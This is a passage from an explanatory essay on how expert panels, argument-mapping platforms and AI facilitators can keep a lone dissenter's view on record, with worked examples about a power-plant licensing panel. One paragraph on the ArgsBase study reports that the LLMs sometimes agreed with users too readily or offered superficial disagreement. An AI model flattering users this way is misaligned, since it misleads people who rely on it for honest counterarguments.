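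Other critics say that the weights depend too much on which seed questions the organizers choose. Calleo adds that these questions are often related. If ten of them ask about glaciers in the same unusually warm year, everyone who expected a normal year will be wrong ten times for the same reason, while an expert who always predicts extreme melting may look very accurate. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in a test that should have rejected 5%. In three real studies with 18 to 21 seed questions, Calleo estimates that the questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. So the method may discard some experts, whether or not they dissent, on weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests.

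### Reaching one answer by discussion

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion instead of a test. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes the process. A facilitator trains the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities, and each expert then gives an individual distribution. The group discusses the differences and agrees on a single distribution, while software draws the individual and group curves. The organizers keep a written record of the session.

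The experts have to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe about the risk after hearing the whole discussion, not on the risk itself. Such an observer might decide that the tenth expert has a one-in-ten chance of being right about the backup system, and put the risk at about 2%. After reading the accident report, the observer might put it much higher. The other nine experts could accept either estimate as a fair summary and still believe the risk is 0.1%.

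Discussion lets the quality of a reason affect the result, which no formula that combines only numbers can do. But the nine experts who agree also help decide what the observer would think, and they may imagine someone who shares their view. The tenth has to object face to face, under the social pressure that Asch and later researchers measured. Much depends on the facilitator, and on whether the minister sees the individual curves as well as the group's.

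The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines discussion with a formula. Experts make private estimates, then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss them, then make new private estimates, which the organizers pool. Unlike most Delphi studies, it includes live discussion. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, explains that participants try to agree on what terms mean but don't seek consensus on the answers. Scores stay anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

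*Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model* describes a study of how an oyster parasite spreads. The organizers split 18 experts into two groups because they believed discussion works best with fewer than ten people. They also asked 15 calibration questions. The two specialists who helped write the questions couldn't take part in the workshop, which is a drawback in a field with few experts.

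IDEA preserves a dissenting view better than SHELF, because the tenth expert can explain the accident report aloud and still write down 20% in private. However, the final formula can still hide that view when it combines the estimates. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* says the protocol recommends averaging the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately, but notes mixed evidence on whether this works as well as pooling distributions.

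There is little evidence on which procedure is best overall. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available methods and found that recommendations on almost every choice lacked empirical support. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, suggests that working as a group doesn't have to make experts overconfident.

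### The ice sheets and a disputed tail

These choices greatly affected estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. In 2013, Bamber and Aspinall published expert estimates combined with Cooke's model. De Vries and van de Wal reanalyzed the experts' answers in 2015 and built what they called a consensus distribution. Bamber and colleagues replied in a 2016 commentary that this method amounted to averaging percentiles, which can erase one expert's warning.

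Suppose nine experts put the 95th percentile of sea-level rise at 50 cm, while a tenth puts the median at 300 cm and the 95th percentile at 500 cm. Averaging the 95th percentiles gives 95 cm. But if each expert has a one-in-ten chance of being right, there is at least a 5% chance of more than 300 cm, because the tenth expert alone contributes that much. The linear pool's 95th percentile is therefore at least 300 cm.

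The commentary shows that this happens because averaging percentiles is equivalent to taking a harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A region that one expert considers very unlikely therefore ends up with little probability, whatever the others say. In 18 of 33 professional studies, the averaged percentiles fitted the seed questions so poorly that a standard 5% test would reject them, which is good evidence that the method gives false confidence.

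Performance weighting can shrink a tail too. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a briefing note, written for the next ice-sheet study, that compares two ways of combining nine experts' forecasts for 2100 with 3 °C of warming. The 95th percentile was 112 cm with equal weights and 72 cm with the best-scoring performance weights, which used only two of the nine experts. According to the note, equal weighting tends to be statistically accurate but to give wide ranges. Performance weighting narrowed the range partly by dropping the experts who made it wide, and nobody can check until 2100 whether those experts were wrong.

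The full study brought together 22 experts in two workshops in 2018. They answered 16 seed questions, discussed the main questions as a group and gave their estimates privately. They could revise their estimates after seeing preliminary results, but few did. The organizers removed the relevant answers from two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. A similar misunderstanding is one possible explanation for the outlier on the minister's panel, and the study's organizers could check for it only because they had the individual answers.

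The best-scoring pool would again have used two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a looser cutoff that kept eight, to represent both workshops, and the pool scored almost as well. With 5 °C of warming, its median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 cm and its 95th percentile was 178 cm. Adding the other causes of sea-level rise raised the 95th percentile above 2 m. The Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had given a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets under a roughly comparable scenario. A likely range leaves out the most extreme third of the probability. For 2200, the pool's likely range ended at 251 cm, but its 95th percentile was 750 cm.

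Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, show how much disagreement among the eight remaining experts is hidden by the pool. The two most heavily weighted experts expected average contributions of 79 cm and 43 cm. One expert's 95th percentile was just under 1 m and another's was 2.1 m, while the pool's was 1.65 m (these figures leave out a small baseline adjustment). All eight had passed the same calibration test, so the test couldn't show which of them was right about the tail.

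The experts had also estimated whether extreme melting in one place would coincide with extreme melting elsewhere. Including these estimates raised the pooled probability of more than 2 m of sea-level rise from the ice sheets from 1% to 4.8%. The median fell slightly, so a report that gave only the median would have missed this increase.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report keeps disputed high-end projections of sea-level rise separate from its other projections. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* describes two of the report's scenarios. In a scenario with high emissions, processes that scientists can model with medium confidence would raise the sea by 0.55 to 0.90 m by 2100. A separate low-likelihood scenario includes processes that they understand less well, and its 83rd percentile is 1.61 m. The second scenario also assumes higher emissions, so the poorly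 understood processes don't account for the whole difference. Because the scenarios are separate, a planner designing a sea wall can see the larger number and what it depends on.

### Publishing every expert's answer beside the pool

A pooled risk of 2.09% could come from ten experts who all say 2.09%, or from nine who say 0.1% and one who says 20%. In the first case, the experts agree that the risk is modest. In the second, they have a factual dispute about the backup system, which an inspection could settle. Publishing the individual answers takes almost no effort and lets the minister see which case she faces.

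Reporting each expert's probability also lets readers redo the calculation. A reader who distrusts the seed questions can switch to equal weights, and one who believes the tenth expert's theory has an even chance of being right can work out a risk of about 10%. Neither could do this from the pooled probability alone. Readers can also see how much the result depends on one person. This matters because *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' errors include some enormous ones, and that averages of such numbers may never stabilize.

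It may sometimes be better not to pool experts' judgments. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation* argues that large differences between experts may reflect separate schools of thought, and recommends analyzing how each school's view affects the decision. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts often hold a wider range of opinions than consensus documents report, and that elicitation can include views that only one or a few people raise.

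Experts may be less frank if the public can link their names to their estimates. As a compromise, the ice-sheet study listed its participants by name but identified their scores and estimates only by number.

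## Argument maps that keep dissenting reasoning on record

An argument map is a diagram or database of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack others, and often with a source for each. It can show the minister why one expert puts the risk at 20% and how the other nine would reply. Unlike a vote, a map records each claim only once, no matter how many people make it. If nine experts all say that the plant's two systems have never failed together, that claim gets one entry, and so does the tenth expert's warning.

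### From IBIS to Kialo

Many online maps use a notation called IBIS (issue-based information systems), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed around 1970. Its entries are issues (questions), ideas (possible answers), pros, and cons. In 1988, Conklin and Begeman described gIBIS, a hypertext version for policy discussions. In *The MIT Collaboratorium*, Klein (2007) reports that such tools had mostly served small groups, usually in one room with a facilitator who drew the map.

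Klein wanted thousands of people to build an argument map together. In his system, later renamed the Deliberatorium, contributors split their input into single points and attach each one where it belongs on the map. People who disagree with a claim must add a counterargument instead of editing the claim to weaken it. Klein calls this rule "live and let live" in an article for the Management Innovation eXchange. On a wiki, by contrast, nine experts could rewrite a tenth expert's warning.

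Klein's early example of what a map can add came from Debatemapper, which became DebateGraph. Its users mapped the commentary on a 2007 speech by Tony Blair about politics and the media. Most of the articles made only a few points each, but together they formed a developed reply. The students in the hidden-profile experiments needed a similar way to combine what they knew, since each held only part of the case for the best candidate.

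Kialo, a public debating site, has a simpler structure. Each debate starts from a thesis, and every further claim argues for or against the claim above it. Kialo's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* defines duplicates as claims that serve the same "argumentative purpose". While someone is writing a claim, the software lists existing claims with similar wording. The writer can link to one of them instead, so a single claim can appear in several places.

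Both platforms can hold a claim back before others see it. On the Deliberatorium, a moderator checks that a new post makes one point and is in the right place, but isn't supposed to judge whether the point is correct. In some Kialo debates, participants can only suggest claims, which stay hidden until an administrator accepts them. The administrator can also comment on a claim and ask for changes, according to Kialo's *Suggesting Claims*.

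Even a moderator who only checks placement has some power over dissent. If the tenth expert's warning ends up under "future maintenance" instead of "reasons not to license the plant", it no longer counts against the license. Kialo's moderators also reorganize debates as they grow. Beck, Neupane and Carroll warn in *Managing conflict in online debate communities* that conflict among moderators can drive people away.

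Users of the Deliberatorium can rate claims and vote for ideas, and the software shows the ratings but not who gave them. On Kialo, people rate a claim's impact from 0 to 4, based on how convincing it is and how relevant it is to the claim above. Kialo's *About Voting* explains that voting is off by default and that administrators can hide other people's votes, so that participants don't simply vote with the majority. None of these ratings is a probability, so a map needs a separate field for the tenth expert's 20%. Otherwise it will record the reasons for the dissent but not how strong it is.

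### A small map of the warning

The dispute on the minister's panel could begin with four claims:

- **Proposal:** "License the plant now."
- **Warning**, which attacks the proposal: "One fault could stop both the main system and the backup." The source is the accident report.
- **Objection**, which attacks the warning: "That accident happened in a design nobody uses any more."
- **Rebuttal**, which attacks the objection: "This plant's two systems share a power line, just as they did in that design." The source is the wiring plan.

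In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for working out which claims in such a map survive. It is called abstract argumentation because it ignores what the claims say and looks only at which ones attack which. *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* sets out the definitions:

- A set of claims defends a claim if it attacks everything that attacks that claim.
- A set is admissible if its members don't attack each other and it defends all of them.
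- A preferred extension is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.
- The grounded extension is the most cautious result. To find it, start with the claims that nothing attacks, add every claim they defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

Nothing attacks the rebuttal, so it enters the grounded extension first. It defends the warning by defeating the objection. The extension therefore consists of the rebuttal and the warning. The proposal fails even though nine experts favor it, because the method doesn't count supporters.

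Now one of the nine adds a fifth claim: "Last month's inspection found separate power lines." The inspection report and the wiring plan contradict each other, so each claim attacks the other. Every claim on the map now has an attacker, and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions:

- the rebuttal and the warning;
- the inspection, the objection and the proposal.

The map keeps both positions, each with its reasons. The grounded extension is empty, which means the map can't settle the question and doesn't show that the plant is safe. But the minister can see that the whole dispute depends on one power line, and she can send an engineer to inspect it.

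A platform can produce this result only if it lets two claims attack each other. *Collective Argumentation* (2021) notes that a map can have more than one preferred extension, or winning set, only if it contains a cycle. A Kialo debate is normally a tree, in which each claim replies to one other claim, so it has exactly one winning set. On a tree, the inspection would be a reply to the rebuttal and nothing would attack it, so the warning would lose until somebody answered the inspection.

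When a method accepts unanswered claims by default, the claims at the ends of threads largely determine which others are accepted. Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Who has the last word?*, found this effect throughout Kialo's debates. Refusing to count unanswered claims doesn't remove their influence. A dissenter or the majority can therefore win either because the other side has no answer or because it has stopped reading.

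Support links can also work against a dissenter. The Kialo studies convert them into attacks before deciding which claims win. Under the rule in *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates*, a claim that attacks a supporting reason also attacks whatever that reason supports. If a sympathizer backs the warning by claiming that the operator has hidden accidents before, and someone shows that this is false, the warning fails too, even though the wiring plan still supports it. A fairer rule would reject only the false reason and let the warning stand on the others.

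### How votes can bury the warning again

A map that gives every claim one entry can still rank the entries by popularity. Klein's 2007 design shows the titles of busy articles in larger type and proposes a "hot list" with the most popular suggestions at the top. It also proposes passing ratings along the chains of pros and cons to measure how much the community likes an idea. A simple formula of this kind, for a map in which each claim has at most one attacker, would be

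score = (average rating / 4) × (1 − attacker's score).

In the table, the ten experts rate the four original claims from 0 to 4. Nine of them haven't read the wiring plan, so they rate the rebuttal only 1.

| Claim | Rating from each of the nine | Rating from the tenth | Score | In the grounded extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 4 | 0 | 0.86 | No |
| Warning | 0 | 4 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Objection | 4 | 0 | 0.61 | No |
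| Rebuttal | 1 | 4 | 0.33 | Yes |

The two methods give opposite answers for every claim. A minister who sorted the map by score would find the warning at the bottom.

New evidence doesn't raise the warning's score much either. If the nine read the wiring plan and raise their rating of the rebuttal to 4, the objection's score drops to zero. But the warning rises only to 0.10, because the nine zeros it received earlier still count, and the proposal stays at 0.81. Software could ask people to rate a claim again whenever the main objection to it fails. Klein suggests a related check that compares the idea a person votes for with the arguments they rated highly. It would show the nine that they now accept the rebuttal but still vote for the license. They may have other good reasons for their vote, but they would have to add them to the map.

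Votes can help readers find good arguments, but the advantage over reading the oldest replies first is small. *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* simulated someone reading only part of a discussion, using 4,365 Kialo discussions with an average of 29 claims each. It compared the claims that seemed to be winning at that point with the actual winners, meaning the claims that survive the attacks on the map, whether or not they are true. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was about 0.44 when the reader took the best-rated replies first and 0.43 when the reader took the oldest first. These averages don't show what happens to claims that only one person supports. A platform could use ratings to suggest what to read first, and show every unanswered attack on a leading proposal next to it, whatever the attack's rating.

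### What trials of mapping platforms found

In the first large test of Klein's system, 220 master's students at the University of Naples spent three weeks discussing how Italy should use biofuels and wrote nearly 2,000 posts. Klein reports that about two thirds of posts were structured correctly at first and about 85% by the end, and that most of the others needed only a simple fix, such as changing "idea" to "pro". Subject experts judged the map remarkably comprehensive, but the test had no comparison group, so another tool might have done as well. Two part-time moderators were enough to support the students, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate* reports that they were critical to keeping the map logical.

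In 2012, researchers divided 640 supporters of Italy's Democratic Party into four balanced groups to discuss electoral reform for three weeks, according to Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015). Two groups used the Deliberatorium, an argument map, and two used an ordinary forum for comparison. Only 373 people logged in, and only 194 posted. Deliberatorium users were no more likely to drop out than forum users.

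| | Map | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators' time during the discussion | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Time spent turning the posts into a map afterwards | none | 160 hours |
| Ideas | 78 | 290 |

Mapping takes less work overall than a forum if the organizers want a structured record, and much more if they don't. The map's users proposed far fewer ideas than the forum's users but examined each one more thoroughly, with more than twice as many arguments per idea.

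Accounts of user activity in this experiment differ. Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, report that the forum produced more activity and that its users thought they had collaborated better, while map users looked at and rated each other's posts more. Spada, Klein and colleagues, in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, found no significant difference in activity or retention. Klein, Spada and Paulson later wrote that the map was less intuitive but produced more interactions. The three accounts may rest on different counts, and each has authors who helped run the experiment. Both Iandoli and colleagues and Klein and colleagues report that map users made fewer self-referential arguments.

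The drop from 290 ideas to 78 should worry anyone who wants to preserve minority views, because a map can only preserve what people enter. The experiment doesn't show why map users entered fewer ideas, but having to find the right place for each point may discourage people who have something unusual to say. One remedy is to let people write freely first and build the map afterwards. When a reader of Klein's article suggested that participants contribute before seeing other people's posts, Klein agreed that it could probably only help. It would also record people's views before they learn what the majority thinks, as the sheet of paper did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

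Maps may also make disagreement less unpleasant. *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) compares a forum with an argument map in a randomized trial. More than 400 people per group, nearly all in the UK, discussed eight newspaper articles without moderators. Software rated each post's toxicity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.19 for 915 forum posts and 0.14 for 812 map posts, and posts above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum. Klein attributes the difference to forum users having to compete for attention, while a map keeps every point visible. However, the software is unreliable on individual posts. It gives a very low score to a sarcastic remark about someone being a "quote unquote expert", the kind of comment a lone dissenter might well receive.

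In *Deliberation and Decision Making Online*, King (2018) examined a dozen deliberation platforms, including DebateGraph and the Deliberatorium, and named funding, recruitment and getting people's attention among the main barriers.

### Maps that an AI builds

LLMs could take over much of the mapping. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, March 2026) introduces ArgsBase, a system in which one person discusses a topic with two LLMs while a third moderates. A fourth model, the analyzer, continuously updates a summary, lists of points of agreement and open questions, and an argument map. The user never has to decide what counts as a pro or where it belongs in the map.

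Twelve people tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All of them found it easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives. The study had no comparison group. One participant noticed that the models sometimes agreed with the user too readily. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the models' responses may be biased toward pleasing the user, or may include superficial disagreement that only looks like opposition. They don't report how many claims the analyzer missed, invented or linked wrongly.

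The analyzer's instructions also cover only each claim and the premises that support it, though a map should show attacks too. A map of the minister's panel made this way could list "license the plant" and "one fault could stop both systems" as two well-supported claims, without showing that the second is a reason against the first. The list of open questions might include the power line, but only if the model classifies it as unresolved.

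If software recorded the rebuttal as supporting the objection instead of attacking it, that one error would make the warning fail and the proposal win. The path from the rebuttal to the proposal has three links, so if software got each link right 85% of the time, independently, it would get the whole path right only 61% of the time. Organizers could measure the real error rate by having two people map a sample of the discussion by hand, then counting the claims the software missed and the links it reversed, separately for majority and minority views. The separate counts matter because LLM summaries represent rare opinions worse than common ones, as Zhu and colleagues found.

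#### Merging similar claims

Large maps need a way to combine duplicates. Klein once tried software that suggested where to place a post, but turned it off because it missed too much. By 2025 he thought software could mostly automate duplicate detection using text embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers that can be compared. He gives no error rate.

Similar wording can hide the difference that matters most. Consider two claims:

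- "The backup system could fail."
- "The backup system could fail together with the main one."

All ten experts accept the first claim, since any machine can fail, but only the tenth believes the second. Software that treats the two claims as duplicates and keeps the more common one would delete the dissent, and the map would then seem to show that everyone had already considered it.

A better test for merging two claims is whether the same replies answer both. Proof that the two systems have separate power lines would weaken the second claim but not the first, so the claims are different. Kialo's criterion of "argumentative purpose" is close to this test, and Kialo leaves the decision to the writer. An AI could propose merges in the same way, keeping the original wording underneath and letting the author undo the merge.

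### Keeping a question open

The Deliberatorium saves every version of an article, so users can restore an earlier one if somebody damages it. They can also put articles on a watchlist and get a message when anything changes. If someone softens "will fail together" to "might fail", the tenth expert finds out and can object.

Maps also make it easy to find gaps, such as questions without answers and answers without arguments. A list of unanswered objections would be especially useful to the minister, but it needs more detail than "no reply", which could mean that the nine looked for an answer and failed to find one, or that they never saw the objection. The record could give the date of each objection, the people asked to respond, and whether they accepted it, disputed it or ignored it. This would also reduce the advantage of having the last word, because readers could tell an argument that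 has survived scrutiny from one posted just before the deadline.

At some point the minister has to decide, and the question closes. A watchlist will tell her if someone edits the map, but not if something changes at the plant. Before closing the question, the panel could therefore write down what would reopen it, for example:

- an inspection that finds any part shared by the two systems;
- a test in which both systems fail within the same hour;
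- a similar accident at another plant with this design.

Each condition needs a person responsible for checking it and a date for the next check. The nine can agree to such a list without changing their estimates, since they expect none of the conditions to be met.

The record also has to outlast the software. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Deliberatorium* (2021), last updated in June 2023, lists the platform as inactive. A plant may run for forty years, so the minister should keep a copy of the map, with its sources and reopening conditions, that people can read without the original program.

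## AI that argues for the minority or speaks for it

If the one expert who opposes licensing the plant keeps quiet or isn't on the panel, an argument map will show no objections. An AI could supply the missing objections by writing its own counterarguments, passing on a member's dissent anonymously, or arguing on behalf of people who aren't on the panel. Groups were asking members to argue against the majority long before LLMs existed, and psychologists have studied how well that works.

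### Assigned dissent and real dissent

A devil's advocate argues against the plan a group favors, even if they personally agree with it. The Catholic Church created such a post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. In a related technique called dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a rival plan.

Both techniques seem to work better than seeking consensus. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either one made better recommendations than their average member did, while consensus groups did not. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the same approaches among middle managers. Both techniques again led to better decisions than consensus, but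 the managers accepted those decisions less readily. According to *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk), earlier research also favored both techniques over relying on experts without structured conflict.

These comparisons don't show how an appointed critic compares with someone who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Given eight amounts to choose from, all of them preferred less than $150,000. The messages they received were scripted. In some scripts, everyone else agreed with the participant. In others, one person argued for a high amount, either out of conviction or because the experimenter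 had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts defending their own position, even though the technique is meant to make people question it.

The second experiment tested whether it matters what the devil's advocate believes. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, so she differed from the real dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only those who faced the real dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate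 made no significant difference, whether her own opinion matched her assigned one, opposed it or was unknown.

Nemeth thinks role-playing fails partly because it takes no courage. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

Her experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups decided correctly. Other researchers found a similar pattern in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, described in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor, and a real minority prevented this better than a devil's advocate did.

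A devil's advocate may still be useful alongside a real dissenter. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied what stops groups from continuing to put money into a losing option. Groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. The tendency to keep funding the losing option weakened in groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

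### How an AI takes the minority's side

By Nemeth's reasoning, an LLM should make a poor dissenter, because everyone knows that somebody instructed it to disagree. But unlike a human devil's advocate, it has no career or friendships to lose by challenging powerful members of a group.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that joins a group chat and posts counterarguments to the majority's view after about every eight human messages. One part of the software summarizes that view, another acknowledges it and then gently questions it, and a third blocks objections too similar to earlier ones.

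Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, use an LLM to decide when to intervene instead of following a fixed schedule. After each message, the LLM rates three options from 0 to 100 by how much each would benefit the group. The options are a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's-advocate message. If the highest rating is above 70, a second LLM call writes the corresponding message. The devil's-advocate rating goes up when people agree quickly without exploring alternatives.

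**Relaying a member's dissent.** *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a dissenter write to the AI privately. The AI paraphrases the message and posts it as its own opinion. When it has no private message to pass on, it posts a counterargument it wrote itself, so the other members can't tell whether a post came from a dissenter. An ordinary anonymous note would reveal that somebody disagrees, and in a small group the others can often guess who.

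**Steelmanning an absent position.** *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2026) describes an AI that draws on a Dutch climate survey of over 12,000 people. Software sorted the respondents into clusters, and an LLM wrote a profile of each cluster's attitudes, motives and arguments. During a discussion, the AI picks the profile whose views are most clearly missing. It works out what such a person would object to, searches a document library for evidence, and posts a short description of the person along with their arguments.

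On the minister's panel, a counterargument writer might ask what could make both systems fail at once, even if no expert had thought of it. A relay would pass on the tenth expert's warning. A steelman could bring in engineers from a similar plant who aren't on the panel.

### How to test a steelman

The most direct way to test a steelman is to ask people who hold the view whether they accept it. The tenth expert could read the AI's version of the warning and say whether they would sign it and what is missing. "The backup system might not be reliable enough" would fail because it leaves out that one fault could stop both systems. In a stricter test, people who hold the view choose between the AI's text and their own for the report to the minister. If they prefer the AI's text, it probably states their view more strongly than theirs did.

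The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, measures whether someone can pass for a supporter of a view they don't hold. To try it on an AI, researchers could mix its texts with an equal number written by real supporters, then have other supporters guess which are which. The AI passes if the guessers are right only about half the time. With 100 independent guesses, luck alone would produce 60 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time, so a result that high would suggest that the guessers can spot the AI's texts.

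Passing this test shows only that a text sounds like a typical supporter. An AI could pass by imitating the clichés and weak arguments that real supporters use, without making the best case for their view. The test is also useless for a view with only one known holder, since nobody is left to act as judge. That holder can still be asked to approve the text, but holders may approve a text that exaggerates the evidence in their favor, so somebody still has to check the facts.

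Xia and colleagues measured how listeners reacted to the AI's arguments, not whether people in the survey clusters would have recognized their own views in them. They acknowledge that LLMs may introduce bias when selecting and simulating missing people. If nobody who holds a position can check the AI's version of it, a report should present that version as a guess about what such people think.

### Early experiments with AI devil's advocates

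In 2024, Chiang, Lu and colleagues built an LLM devil's advocate for groups making decisions with help from another AI. A year later, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* reviewed such work and concluded that these agents could criticize an AI's output effectively but struggled to counter a group's prevailing opinion.

The team's experiment had 48 participants in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". With AI counterarguments, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. Juniors' satisfaction rose the most, from 4.08 to 4.96. Their psychological safety, the feeling that they could disagree without being punished for it, rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this increase could be due to chance.

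To measure whether groups got the right answer, Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. As in the hidden-profile experiments, nobody could see the whole case for the best candidate. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members knew four of them, and each member knew two more that the others didn't. The AI knew none of the ratings. Without AI, 32.6% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 56.5% with it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

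This is a large improvement, but the devil's advocate may not have caused it. The AI also wrote summaries and nudged quiet members, and the researchers didn't test each function separately. They counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The AI more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote, so some of the gain may have come from helping people agree. Even the groups that shared the most brought up an average of only 2.3 of the six privately held ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

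### Three seniors and one junior

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared AI counterarguments with message relaying. They randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to 24 groups, again with three seniors and one junior each. Every group decided whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. It made one decision without AI and the other with either AI counterarguments alone or a system that could also relay the junior's private messages. Only the junior knew about the relay.

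Each decision had a safe option, a bold one and an unattractive compromise. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability, and told juniors to prove their worth with bold decisions, even risky ones. Juniors also believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone was paid the same.

| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Relay and counterarguments |
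|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

With AI counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalized, and participants described a more open atmosphere. One participant said the discussion became "more fluid" because the AI kept arguing back. But juniors didn't feel safer or write more than without AI.

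The relay was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and less influential with it. They typed more text in about the same number of messages, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors' ratings hardly changed.

The drop in psychological safety may be larger than it looks. The average of 4.25 without AI includes juniors who later got only counterarguments. Their scores with counterarguments have exactly the same average and spread as in the 2025 experiment, so these are probably the same 12 groups. Juniors in those groups averaged 3.67 without AI, so the other juniors would have averaged about 4.83. The relay would then have lowered their score by about 1.7 points instead of 1.1, but these figures come from only 12 juniors.

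#### Why the relay backfired

Seniors often dismissed what the AI wrote. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one told the researchers. This hurt nobody's feelings when the AI had written the counterargument itself, but when it was relaying a junior's message, the junior saw their own opinion dismissed and couldn't say it was theirs. One junior had expected the opinion to get more recognition coming from the AI, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

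The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say openly and what to send privately, and then wait for the AI's next turn. By then the conversation could have moved on. One junior complained that the AI had put an idea "too formally".

The design may also have deprived juniors of an ally like the one who helped Asch's subjects. An AI that disagrees with the seniors on its own could be such an ally. But each relayed message replaced a counterargument that the AI would otherwise have written, so juniors who used the relay got their own opinion back instead of independent support. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

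About 80% of the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preferences. Neither option was correct, and the juniors had been told to favor the bold one, so this doesn't show that the groups ignored good advice. The seniors had instructions too, so they had little reason to give in. The roles are also the reverse of those on the minister's panel, where the lone dissenter warns of danger.

#### What a relay does to the record

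Relaying a dissent through an AI can also hide that an expert holds it. If the tenth expert sends the warning through the AI and publicly agrees with the others, the minister will read that ten experts put the risk at 0.1% and that an AI raised a concern about the backup system. She will see the concern and the reason for it, but she can't tell that a qualified person believes it and puts the risk at 20%.

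Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders preview, edit and approve the AI's wording and choose when it appears. They also think people might take a relayed message more seriously if it clearly came from a human, even an anonymous one. On a panel of ten, the AI could post the warning as "a member of this panel believes" and keep its author fairly well hidden, but in a group of three seniors and one junior, the same label would identify the junior. Where people could lose their jobs for dissenting, the original design might still be the only safe one. The experiment had no such stakes and didn't test a human label.

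### Looking for common ground or for missing views

Xia and colleagues compared their steelmanning AI with one that summarized the discussion and looked for common ground. Sixteen students in four groups discussed two Dutch climate policies, one requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy efficient and the other expanding offshore wind power. Each group discussed one policy with each AI. Each discussion lasted 15 minutes, and the AI posted a message every three minutes.

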